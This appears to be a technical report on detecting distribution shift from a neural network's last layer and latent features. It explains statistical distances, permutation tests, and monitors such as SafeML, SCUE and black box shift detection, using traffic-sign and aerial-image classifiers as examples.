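# Detecting distribution shift from a neural network's last layer and latent features

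## What distribution shift is and what a monitor should catch

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is a common reason why neural networks that do well in testing fail after release. Training fits a network to examples from particular cameras, places and seasons, and high accuracy on those examples guarantees little about accuracy on others. The failure also tends to be silent, because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, even an input that belongs to none of them.

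A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the network and raises an alarm when the network's answers may no longer be reliable. Many monitors store a description of trusted data and measure how far incoming data differ from it. The data can be the raw inputs or the numbers the network computes while producing an answer.

### From pixels to predicted class

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical neural network to recognise traffic signs for a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles. The network takes in a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Three convolutional layers slide small filters over the image to map where certain patterns occur, and pooling layers shrink the maps. A further layer condenses the maps into 256 numbers. The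 final layer combines those numbers into 43 raw scores, called logits, one for each kind of sign in the German dataset the network was trained on.

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards their overall size.

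Information is also lost before the logits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write a classifier as softmax(*c*(*e*(*x*))), where *e* turns the image *x* into the features of the penultimate layer (the 256 numbers in the traffic-sign network) and *c* turns those features into logits. Two images with identical features therefore get identical logits, however different their pixels, and a monitor that reads only the logits cannot tell them apart.

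*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts existing monitors by whether they observe a network's inputs, internal representations or outputs. The survey covers only monitors that leave the network unchanged, so engineers can add them to a certified system without retraining anything.

Authors use "last layer" to mean different things. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), two of the monitors take their input from "the last layer before classification", which is the penultimate layer. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) describes a single metric first as inspecting the second-to-last layer and then as sampling the last layer's neurons. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic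 potentials* (2022) refers to a "last-layer latent space". In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), monitoring the last layer means tracking gradients for that layer's parameters rather than its outputs. In this report, the last layer is the one that produces the logits and, after normalisation, the softmax probabilities. Latent features are the activations (the output numbers) of any layer between the input and the last layer, including the penultimate layer.

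### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of the input *X* and the correct class *Y* factors in two ways, P(*X*,*Y*) = P(*Y*|*X*)P(*X*) = P(*X*|*Y*)P(*Y*), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation of the data-testing library DataEval, illustrates these shifts with a system that finds vehicles in images.

**Covariate shift** changes P(*X*) but not P(*Y*|*X*). For example, engineers might train a system on clear daytime images and then run it in heavy fog. A truck in fog is still a truck, but the training set contains few such images, so the network's approximation of the relation between image and label is mostly extrapolation there. The documentation is therefore too generous when it describes the model's decision boundaries as still correct in this case.

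**Label shift** changes P(*Y*) but not P(*X*|*Y*). Suppose targets make up half of the training images but only 5% of images in the field, and the network classifies 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets correctly in both settings. With the training mix, it labels half of the images "target", and 90% of those labels are right. In the field, it labels 14% of images "target" (4.5% rightly and 9.5% wrongly), so about two in three of those labels are wrong, although overall accuracy is still 90%.

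**Concept shift**, often called concept drift, changes P(*Y*|*X*) but not P(*X*). DataEval mentions changes in labelling standards as an example. If the operators decide that pickups count as "trucks" instead of "cars", the distribution of images stays the same, but the network's old answers for pickups become wrong.

Label shift usually changes P(*X*), which is a mixture of the classes weighted by P(*Y*), so a monitor can hope to detect it without knowing the correct answers. In the example, the share of "target" predictions drops from 50% to 14%. Pure concept shift leaves P(*X*) unchanged. Because the network is a fixed function of *X*, the distributions of its features, logits and probabilities also stay the same, and no comparison of unlabelled data will show a difference at any layer. Real changes are seldom pure, as DataEval also notes, and often mix all three kinds of shift.

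### Population change, unusual inputs and model errors

People who build monitors may want to know whether the population of inputs has changed, whether one input is unusual, or whether the model is wrong about that input. Papers often use one of these as a proxy for another, although any one can be true when the other two are false.

A population of inputs can change even when no single input is unusual and the network makes no mistakes. For example, a car that moves from town streets to a motorway passes a different mix of signs, but each photograph may still resemble the training photographs, and the network may classify all of them correctly.

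A single input can be unusual even when the population is stable and the model's answer is right. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and classified them with a ResNet-34, a common image classifier. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original images and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as brightness increased. The model still classified one washed-out cat correctly at the highest brightness. A test on the population won't detect such an image if it appears only once in several thousand inputs. There is also no obvious brightness at which an image stops belonging to the training distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at the level where accuracy was 80.4% would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

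The model can also be wrong about an ordinary input. The same network misclassified 6.3% of the unaltered test images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that even the training set usually contains images that the trained classifier gets wrong.

Unusual inputs are commonly called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Guérin and colleagues call an input out-of-model-scope if a given network gets it wrong. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer and Ω(*x*) the correct one, the model's scope is the set of inputs for which *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*). A network with different weights has a different scope. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead defines an input as out of scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features its output stage relies on, whether or not the answer is correct.

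Researchers have often confused OOD inputs with errors. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treated detecting them as two related problems and used the highest softmax probability for both. Most later detectors followed this pattern. Guérin and colleagues observe that the methods for the two tasks do not really differ, but researchers score them differently, either on how well they detect foreign data or on how well they detect mistakes. They argue for scoring detectors on mistakes because a safety monitor exists to stop those, and their argument is convincing for that purpose.

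Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, keep both targets and add a third from aviation and automotive engineering, the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions, such as weather or time of day, for which engineers designed the system. An image of a runway can satisfy all of these conditions and still differ from anything in the training set. They also stress that a threatening input does not necessarily cause a failure, because the model may be robust to it.

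A detector may measure none of these targets. Li and colleagues point out that a feature-based detector tests whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, while a logit-based detector tests whether the network is uncertain which known class to choose. A normal but ambiguous photograph produces high uncertainty, but an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs may produce very little if it shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

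For a stream of data, the counterpart of an individual error is a harmful shift, one that lowers the accuracy of the model in use. Harm depends on the model as well as the data. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others, using only classes that the collections shared. On the harder of the two, ResNet-18 fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, ResNet-50 from 98.4% to 88.2%, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 98.8% to 91.5%. The change in the images was the same for all three, but ResNet-18 lost nearly twice as many percentage points as the transformer. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) aims to detect only deviations that may harm the network's predictions.

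### Testing for change without labels

The direct way to find a harmful shift is to compare predictions with the correct answers, or labels. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that practitioners mainly track performance this way. But labels are scarce once a system is in use. Nobody annotates the signs that a car passes on an ordinary journey, and a hospital may have to wait for a biopsy to learn whether a scan showed a tumour. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025) describes such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

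They separate two statistical tests. A data test checks whether the distribution before release equals the distribution afterwards. A performance test checks whether accuracy, or another measure, has fallen by more than a tolerance that the user sets in advance. The performance test needs labels, but a data test that compares inputs or activations does not, so the hospital can run it continuously and use its alarms to decide when to pay for labels. The weakness of waiting for an alarm before collecting labels is that a data test without labels will miss concept shift.

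The data test compares a **reference sample** with a **window**. The reference sample is a set of trusted data, or the activations those data produce. The window is a group of recent inputs that the monitor tests together, such as the last hundred images. A **two-sample test** computes a number that grows with the difference between the two. Its **null hypothesis** is that both come from the same distribution. Even then, they would differ somewhat by chance, so the number must be compared with the values that chance alone would produce.

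The **p-value** is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. One way to estimate it is to pool the two samples, split the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, measure the difference again, and repeat many times. Suppose 20 of 999 random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one. Counting the real split too, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 0.021. A monitor with an alarm level of 0.05 would therefore raise an alarm. A p-value of 0.021 means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time, not that there is a 2% probability that nothing has changed.

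A **false alarm** is an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. At a level of 0.05, about one in twenty unchanged windows triggers a false alarm, so a monitor that tests a new window every minute would raise about 72 a day. **Power** is the probability of an alarm when a shift is present, so the absence of an alarm from a low-power test is weak evidence that no shift has occurred. Power generally rises with window size. Almansour and Tonguz tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, and most of their detectors flagged more of the shifted windows as the windows grew.

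High power also has a drawback. With enough data, a test will flag differences too small to matter, so a statistically significant shift is not necessarily a harmful one. One of DataEval's tests counts at most 75 samples, however large the batch, to keep trivial changes from registering as significant.

### Model-specific and model-agnostic monitors

The designer still has to choose which numbers to test. A **model-specific** monitor uses the outputs or internal activations of the network it guards. A **model-agnostic** monitor examines the inputs without using that network, though it may use a different one. For example, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) extracts image features with a separate, general-purpose model and tests those features.

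SafeML, a family of monitors based on statistical distances, has both model-agnostic and model-specific versions. In *Q-SafeML*, Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025) call the original model-agnostic because it compares training data with new data and ignores the classifier's internal behaviour. Their own variant, for quantum classifiers, works on the classifier's outputs. The two types are not cleanly separated, however. In the workflow that Farhad and colleagues describe, the original SafeML sorts new samples by predicted class, so it does use the classifier's predictions. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) also calls SafeML model-agnostic, but Arshadizadeh and colleagues describe the method in that paper as a model-specific version built on the last layer and the latent features.

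The main argument for monitoring the guarded network itself is that the same shift can harm one network more than another. A monitor that sees only the inputs must give the same result on the aerial photographs whether ResNet-18 or the vision transformer is running, although one lost almost 14 points and the other about 7. DataEval makes a similar case for tracking the classifier's uncertainty. If a change in lighting alters the pixels but not the confidence of the predictions, a test on the inputs may flag it, but a test on the uncertainty will not.

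A network's activations reflect only the distinctions it learned in training. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because training had not required the network to separate them. A standard feature-based detector distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random dog image as more foreign than a random image from the familiar classes.

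## Measuring the distance between training data and new data

Most of the distances a monitor can use handle one quantity at a time and start from the same description of a sample, whether the input is pixels, features or probabilities.

### The empirical cumulative distribution function

The empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) of a sample gives, for any number *x*, the fraction of the sample that is no larger than *x*. For a sample of *n* values,

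*F*(*x*) = (number of values ≤ *x*) / *n*.

The ECDF is a step function of *x* that rises from 0 to 1. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution and, unlike a histogram, no bin width.

Suppose a monitor records the highest softmax probability for each image. Ten trusted images give the reference sample 0.80, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten recent images give the window 0.55, 0.61, 0.65, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.82, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.96. Let *F* be the ECDF of the reference sample and *G* the ECDF of the window. At *x* = 0.78, *F* is 0 because every reference value is larger, and *G* is 0.6 because six of the ten window values are 0.78 or less.

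### Distances built on the ECDF

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the two staircases:

KS = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|.

In the example, KS is 0.6. It always lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the order of the pooled values, so it would still be 0.6 if the lowest probability in the window were 0.05 instead of 0.55. KS is most sensitive when many values move past a common point, as they do when a network becomes less confident on inputs in general. It is not very sensitive to changes in the tails, because both ECDFs are near 0 or near 1 there and the gap between them must be small.

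Kuiper's distance adds the largest gap in each direction:

Kuiper = max (*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)) + max (*G*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)).

If the values spread out around an unchanged centre, the window's ECDF is above the reference's on the left and below it on the right. KS uses only the larger of these two gaps, while Kuiper's distance adds both, which makes it better at detecting a change in spread. In the example *F* never exceeds *G*, so Kuiper's distance is again 0.6. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) gives the formula for comparing a sample with a known distribution, and the two-sample version replaces that distribution with a second ECDF. *A new ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (Dowd, 2020) has a minimum in its formula where the second maximum should be, although its description of the distance as the sum of the two heights is correct.

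The Cramér-von Mises distance adds up the squared gaps at all the pooled values *z*:

CvM = Σ (*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*))².

The sum here is 3.06. Software often multiplies it by *nm*/(*n*+*m*)², where *n* and *m* are the two sample sizes. The result is 0.765. Because the sum includes every gap, this distance is sensitive to a moderate difference that persists over much of the range.

Anderson and Darling started from the observation that chance opens wider gaps in the middle of the range than at the ends. If a fraction *p* of the population lies below some point, the fraction of a sample below it has variance *p*(1−*p*)/*n*, which is largest at *p* = 0.5. The Anderson-Darling distance therefore divides each squared gap by an estimate of that variation, using the ECDF *H* of the pooled sample:

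AD = Σ (*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*))² / (*H*(*z*)(1 − *H*(*z*))).

The sum leaves out the largest pooled value, where *H* is 1. A gap at the 5th percentile gets about five times the weight of an equal gap at the median. This weighting emphasizes the tails more than Cramér-von Mises does, according to the documentation of the data-analysis library *ELKI* (2019). It suits a shift in which most inputs stay the same and a few become extreme. Dowd writes both sums with absolute gaps instead of squared ones, so values from different software may not be comparable.

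The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two staircases:

Wasserstein = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| d*x*.

When the two samples are the same size, an easier way to compute the distance is to sort both and average the gaps between values of the same rank. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) describes the distance as a difference between quantile functions, and this method follows from that description. In the example, the gaps are 0.25, 0.24, 0.23, 0.20, 0.17, 0.15, 0.13, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.03, and their average is 0.157. This is also the smallest average distance the values would have to move to turn one sample into the other. Arshadizadeh and colleagues use this second definition because it extends to several dimensions.

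The Wasserstein distance is the only one of the five that accounts for how far values move. If the lowest probability in the window fell from 0.55 to 0.05, the distance would rise from 0.157 to 0.207. But it is measured in the units of the data, so a feature that ranges up to 100 will outweigh one that ranges up to 1 if a monitor averages their distances without rescaling them.

Dowd compared these distances by simulation, with 50 values in each sample. When only the mean of a normal distribution changed, KS and Kuiper lagged and the others performed about equally well. When only the variance changed, Kuiper and Wasserstein beat KS, Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling. Dowd's own statistic, DTS, did better still on variance. It applies the Anderson-Darling weights to the Wasserstein area:

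DTS = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| / (*H*(*x*)(1 − *H*(*x*))) d*x*.

These results are a reasonable guide to the strengths of each distance, but the simulations used normal distributions and mixtures of them. The ranking may differ for top-class probabilities because they cluster near their upper limit of 1.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

An ECDF distance examines one feature at a time, so it can miss changes in how features relate to each other. Suppose two features always rise and fall together on the training data and always move in opposite directions on new data, while each feature's own distribution stays the same. The ECDF distance for each feature would be about zero. Multivariate ECDFs exist, but according to the 2015 paper on Wasserstein tests, they are hard to estimate in many dimensions, where kernel-based tests are more popular.

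A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two data points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the ordinary distance between two feature vectors. The kernel is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each population with the average similarity between them:

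MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

Here *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, *y* and *y*′ are independent draws from the new one, and E is the average over all such draws. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, any difference between the distributions gives a positive MMD. A linear kernel, *k*(*x*, *y*) = *x*·*y*, detects only a difference in means.

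With *n* reference points and *m* new ones, the unbiased estimator replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

MMD² ≈ [1/(*n*(*n*−1))] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + [1/(*m*(*m*−1))] Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − [2/(*nm*)] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ).

The first two sums leave out pairs with *i* = *j*, because every point is perfectly similar to itself. For example, suppose the reference probabilities are 0.90 and 0.98, the new probabilities are 0.60 and 0.70, and σ = 0.1. The similarity within the reference pair is 0.726, the similarity within the new pair is 0.607, and the four similarities between the pairs average 0.042. The estimate is 0.726 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.042, or about 1.25, and the maximum is 2. When the two populations are the same, the estimate scatters around zero and is often slightly negative.

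The bandwidth σ matters a great deal because the three terms nearly cancel, whatever the data, if σ is tiny or huge. A tiny σ makes all similarities between distinct points close to 0, and a huge σ makes them close to 1. A common rule of thumb is to set σ to the median distance between pooled points. Methods that need less computation summarise the reference features by their mean and covariance alone. The Mahalanobis distance uses this summary to score single inputs, and the Fréchet distance uses it to score whole windows.

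### From a distance to a p-value

The random splitting described earlier, known as a permutation test, turns any of these distances into a p-value. If both samples come from the same distribution and the observations are independent, each way of splitting the pool is equally likely, and the test's false-alarm rate cannot exceed the chosen level.

The worked example is small enough to compute the p-value exactly by counting. Twenty values can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and 9,690 of those splits give a KS distance of 0.6 or more, so the p-value is 9,690/184,756, or about 0.052. A monitor with an alarm level of 0.05 would not raise an alarm, even though six of the ten new probabilities are lower than every reference value.

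Part of the reason is that, with ten values in each sample, the KS distance can only be a multiple of 0.1. A distance of 0.6 has a p-value of 0.052, and the next possible distance, 0.7, has a p-value of 0.012. The 5% test can therefore raise an alarm only at 0.7 or above, and its actual false-alarm rate is 1.2%. The other part is that KS ignores how far the values fell. The means of the two samples are 0.916 and 0.759, and fewer than 1% of random splits give a difference in means that large. (The difference is 0.157, the same as the Wasserstein distance, because the window's ECDF never drops below the reference's.) The evidence of a change is therefore fairly strong, even though the KS test raises no alarm. More data would also help, since the same distance of 0.6 between samples of 20 has a p-value of about 0.001.

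A designer has to choose the distance measure before the new data arrive. Running several tests and keeping the smallest p-value raises the false-alarm rate above the stated level.

For larger samples there are too many splits to count, so a program draws some at random. A bootstrap test instead draws the new samples with replacement, so one observation can appear several times. Its false-alarm rate is only approximately right for small samples. Dowd's proof that the test is valid assumes that all splits are equally likely, which fits a permutation test, but a later passage describes drawing with replacement.

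Arshadizadeh and colleagues calculate their bootstrap p-value as the fraction of *B* resampled distances at least as large as the observed one. This fraction can be zero, and they report p-values of 0.0000 for misclassified traffic signs. Counting the observed sample as one of the possibilities, as in the earlier example of 21/1,000, prevents this and gives a minimum of 1/(*B*+1). Both kinds of test also need independent observations. Fifty consecutive video frames of one road sign contain much less information than 50 separate photographs, and a test that treats the frames as independent will raise too many alarms.

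Testing many features separately also produces false alarms. In a layer with 256 features, testing each at a significance level of 0.05 will flag about 13 of them on unchanged data. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a feature is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.05/256, or about 0.0002. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the features depend on one another.

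The correction reduces the test's power. With ten values in each sample, a KS distance of 0.9 has a p-value of 0.00022, just above the corrected level, so only complete separation of the two samples would raise an alarm. A permutation test would need at least 5,119 random splits to be able to reach that level. The correction is also stricter than necessary when features are strongly correlated, as they often are within one layer. MMD avoids the correction by testing all the features at once.

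Running even three tests can raise the false-alarm rate. Arshadizadeh and colleagues test the red, green and blue channels separately and, according to their formula, distrust an image if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less. This allows a false-alarm rate of up to 3%. At one point, however, they write that all three channels must deviate.

### SafeML

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos et al., 2020) uses ECDF distances to monitor classifiers. It starts from the Chernoff bound, which uses the overlap between two classes' distributions to set an upper limit on the error of the best possible classifier. It then compares the distributions of a single class in training and in use, and treats a close match as a sign that the classifier is still accurate. Finally, it replaces the bound with ECDF distances, which do not require density estimates.

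The Chernoff bound concerns how hard it is to tell two classes apart, so its guarantee no longer holds when the two classes are replaced with training data and new data from a single class. A change within one class may or may not move data points across the classifier's decision boundary, and Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that some algorithms are robust to certain shifts. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the distance tracks accuracy.

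The procedure has an offline and an online phase, which Farhad and colleagues set out most clearly:

1. Engineers train a classifier on trusted, labelled data.
2. They store the ECDF of each input feature for each class.
3. In use, the monitor collects unlabelled inputs in a buffer.
4. It groups the buffered inputs by the class that the classifier predicts and calculates the ECDF of each feature in each group.
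5. It measures the distance between each new ECDF and the stored one for the same class. A bootstrap p-value, which the developers added later, checks that the distance is larger than chance would produce.
6. If the distance is below a threshold, the system trusts the classifier. If it is slightly above, the monitor collects more data. If it is far above, a human operator or a fallback system takes over.

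SafeML's online documentation leaves the buffer size and the threshold to experts on each application.

Grouping new data by predicted class also helps the monitor detect classification errors. If the classifier mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs, the monitor compares those stop signs with the stored speed limit signs, and the distance grows. But the trusted data is grouped by true label, so an imperfect classifier will produce some distance even when nothing has changed. Grouping the trusted data by predicted class as well would remove this mismatch.

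The first experiments used three artificial datasets, XOR, Spiral and Circle, each with two features and two classes. Aslansefat and colleagues trained five classifiers on each and converted the distances into estimates of accuracy. On XOR, the KS estimates for the four most accurate classifiers were 4 to 7 percentage points from the lowest accuracy in ten rounds of cross-validation. For linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with a straight line, the KS estimate was 77% and the lowest true accuracy was 51%. For the same classifier, the Anderson-Darling estimate was 90%, and the estimate from a mixture of Wasserstein and Anderson-Darling was 99%.

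These estimates were furthest off for the classifier where a warning was most needed. XOR probably makes this worse because its classes depend on the combination of the two features, while each feature alone has much the same distribution in both classes. Misclassifying points therefore changes each feature's ECDF very little.

The fourth dataset, CICIDS2017, contains simulated network traffic with ordinary activity and several kinds of attack. The researchers split a day's traffic at random 100 times, using 70% to build the classifiers and 30% to estimate accuracy, and plotted the distances against accuracy. Kuiper and Wasserstein did best on Wednesday's denial-of-service attacks. On Thursday's attacks on websites, KS was also among the best, though all three varied considerably from one split to the next. The researchers concluded that KS was the most effective overall.

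This work provides only limited evidence that distance correlates negatively with accuracy, although later papers, including Farhad and colleagues', cite it as showing this. The correlation coefficients in the 2020 paper relate the distances to the class labels of the Wednesday data, not to accuracy, and the numbers assigned to the classes have no natural order. The comparisons with accuracy used random splits of each dataset, so they contained no shift between training and use.

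Follow-up studies compared distance with model error more directly. Farhad and colleagues used data from a driving simulator and found that misclassified samples lay further from the training data than correctly classified ones. A monitor in use cannot separate the two groups in advance, however, so its buffer will contain both. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (Akram, Ambekar and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to stock-price forecasts, where the data change over time. For Google shares, the error grew from 25 to 1,287 over successive periods as the Wasserstein distance from the training data rose from 635 to 2,431. The relation was looser for JP Morgan, where a period at distance 67 had more than twice the error of one at distance 79. Large shifts coincided with large errors for both companies, but among moderate shifts, a greater distance did not reliably mean a greater error.

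### Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate

SafeML's threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, and the method doesn't estimate how many errors a given distance implies. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), by Farhad, Sorokos and three others, converts the distance into an estimated error rate called SCUE. A SCUE of 0.3 is an estimate that the classifier will get about 30% of the current batch wrong. A system could then accept different values in different places, and the researchers suggest a more cautious setting for pedestrian detection near schools.

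They built the estimator for a 12-layer convolutional network that recognised German traffic signs with 99.6% accuracy on validation images. The estimator needs examples of failure, so they added artificial fog and frost to a random half of the test set. Half of those images received both effects, a quarter received only fog and a quarter only frost. Accuracy on the corrupted test set was about 64%.

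The researchers then assembled batches of 50 images with a known share of errors, from 0% to 100%. They measured each batch's distance from the training data and fitted a curve across the batches to predict the share of errors from the distance. A quadratic was enough for the ECDF distances. The fitted function returns 0 for any distance below the smallest in the calibration data and 1 for any distance above the largest.

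The paper's text describes the batches as mixtures of inputs from inside and outside the intended operating conditions, but its algorithm mixes correctly and incorrectly classified images. The algorithm is the better guide because the curve requires the true share of errors. SCUE therefore estimates model error. It does not separately judge whether inputs fall within the operating conditions, although the term "scope compliance" suggests that it does.

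The researchers compared six distances: KS, Cramér-von Mises, Anderson-Darling, Wasserstein, DTS and the newly added Epps-Singleton test. The Epps-Singleton test compares the samples' characteristic functions, which are averages of *e*^(*itx*) over each sample, at *t* = 0.4 and *t* = 0.8. For large samples, its statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so it gives a p-value without resampling. A quadratic did not fit the relation between this statistic and the error rate, so the researchers used a logarithmic curve.

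All six handle one feature at a time, and SCUE averages the results. Averaging avoids a Bonferroni correction because it produces a single number, but it dilutes changes that affect only a few features. If only one of 11 features shifts, its distance has a weight of one eleventh in the average.

For the evaluation, the researchers corrupted a separate set of images in three ways and rejected every batch with an estimate above 0.5. A rejection was false if fewer than half of the predictions for the batch were wrong. The table gives the number of correct rejections, false rejections, and bad batches missed.

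| Distance | Frost and fog (as in calibration) | Frost and snow | Motion and defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér-von Mises | 6 / 3 / 2 | 6 / 6 / 2 | 8 / 7 / 0 |
| Anderson-Darling | 6 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 10 / 2 | 8 / 7 / 0 |
| KS | 11 / 0 / 1 | 7 / 7 / 3 | 8 / 5 / 0 |
| Wasserstein | 7 / 7 / 2 | 7 / 13 / 1 | 8 / 8 / 0 |
| DTS | 8 / 9 / 1 | 5 / 14 / 3 | 6 / 17 / 1 |
| Epps-Singleton | 7 / 4 / 1 | 4 / 6 / 4 | 7 / 9 / 0 |

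The curve transferred to new corruptions well enough to catch nearly every bad batch under blur, but it rejected too many acceptable batches. Over all six distances, the share of false rejections rose from 38% with the familiar corruptions to 62% with snow and 54% with blur. The test is also lenient, because a batch with 45% errors counts as acceptable. The number of batches is small, and the researchers formed them with a sliding window, so neighbouring batches probably shared many images and were not independent trials.

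KS has the best record on the familiar corruptions, with no false rejections, but its counts are inconsistent with those for the other distances. Correct rejections plus misses should equal the number of bad batches, which does not depend on the distance used. The sum is 8 or 9 for the other five distances but 12 for KS.

The paper also compares SCUE with SafeML's fixed thresholds on the frost and fog images, this time with an error limit of 40%. SCUE with KS rejected 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15. A specially tuned SafeML threshold for KS rejected none and missed 104. SCUE's graded output cannot explain this advantage. As long as the fitted curve rises with distance, a SCUE cut-off of 0.4 corresponds to a single distance, and a fixed threshold at that distance would reject the same batches. The advantage must come from how the researchers chose the two cut-offs, and they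 chose SCUE's using labelled images with the same corruptions as the test images. The totals of bad batches are inconsistent here too, ranging from 104 to 164 across the methods. SCUE's contribution is a more informative output and a systematic way to calibrate it.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024), from the German institute where several of the researchers work, adds two demonstrations in which SCUE clearly separates the datasets. With traffic signs as the trusted data, SCUE was at most 0.112 on ten batches of signs and at least 0.88 on ten batches of house numbers. For a person detector trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, it was at most 0.152 on COCO and between 0.434 and 0.466 on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. A sign classifier has no right answer for a house number, so a value near 1 is appropriate.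 The institute does not report how well the detector performed on Cityscapes, so an estimate of 0.44 could be accurate or far too high.

### Which layer SCUE reads

In the 2023 paper, SCUE uses one layer of the network, which the paper calls the last. The researchers reduced that layer's 100 outputs to 11 features with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most. The 11 features retained at least 85% of the variance. The paper therefore does not fully support Arshadizadeh and colleagues' description of SCUE as a model-specific monitor of the last layer and the latent features, or Dunn and colleagues' description of it as analysing "internal neural network layers".

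A layer with 100 outputs is unlikely to be the one that produces the class scores, because the German dataset has only 43 classes. Fraunhofer IESE also describes applying the method's principal component analysis to the penultimate layer, but its demonstration used a different network, AlexNet, so it doesn't settle which layer the original experiment used. SCUE therefore most likely monitors what this report calls latent features, taken from the penultimate layer. Nothing in the paper indicates that it also measured distances between logits or softmax probabilities.

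The method is model-specific because the feature extractor is also the classifier being monitored, and the researchers fitted the curve to that classifier's errors. Another network would need new reference features and a new curve. The researchers concede that the method could be called model-dependent, but reply that the network is "only used as a feature extractor". They chose its features because distances between raw pixels only slightly separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones, and the separation was clearer after the network and the principal component analysis had processed the images.

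## Monitoring the last layer

A classifier's outputs are its easiest part to monitor. The network already computes them, there is only one per class, and a customer can log them even if the supplier keeps the rest of the network secret. The simplest output is the predicted class, and a test on predicted classes has a mathematical guarantee for label shift.

### Black box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, treat the classifier as a fixed function *f* that maps an input *x* to a predicted class *ŷ*. Their method, black box shift detection, compares the classes predicted on reference data with those predicted on new data. It does not require the correct classes of the new data or access to the network's internals.

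Let P stand for probabilities on the reference data and Q for probabilities on the new data. Under label shift, the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so Q(*x*|*y*) = P(*x*|*y*). Because *f* is fixed, its answers within each class keep their distribution too:

Q(*ŷ*|*y*) = P(*ŷ*|*y*).

If the network labels 90% of trucks "truck" on the reference data, it will still label 90% of them "truck" when trucks become more common. The share of new inputs that it assigns to class *i* is therefore a sum over the true classes *j*:

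Q(*ŷ* = *i*) = Σⱼ P(*ŷ* = *i* | *y* = *j*) Q(*y* = *j*).

The probabilities P(*ŷ* = *i* | *y* = *j*) form the confusion matrix **C**, which has one column for each true class. If the vectors **p** and **q** hold the true class proportions before and after the shift, the predicted proportions are **Cp** before and **Cq** after. When **C** is invertible, **Cp** = **Cq** only if **p** = **q**, so the predicted proportions change exactly when the true proportions do.

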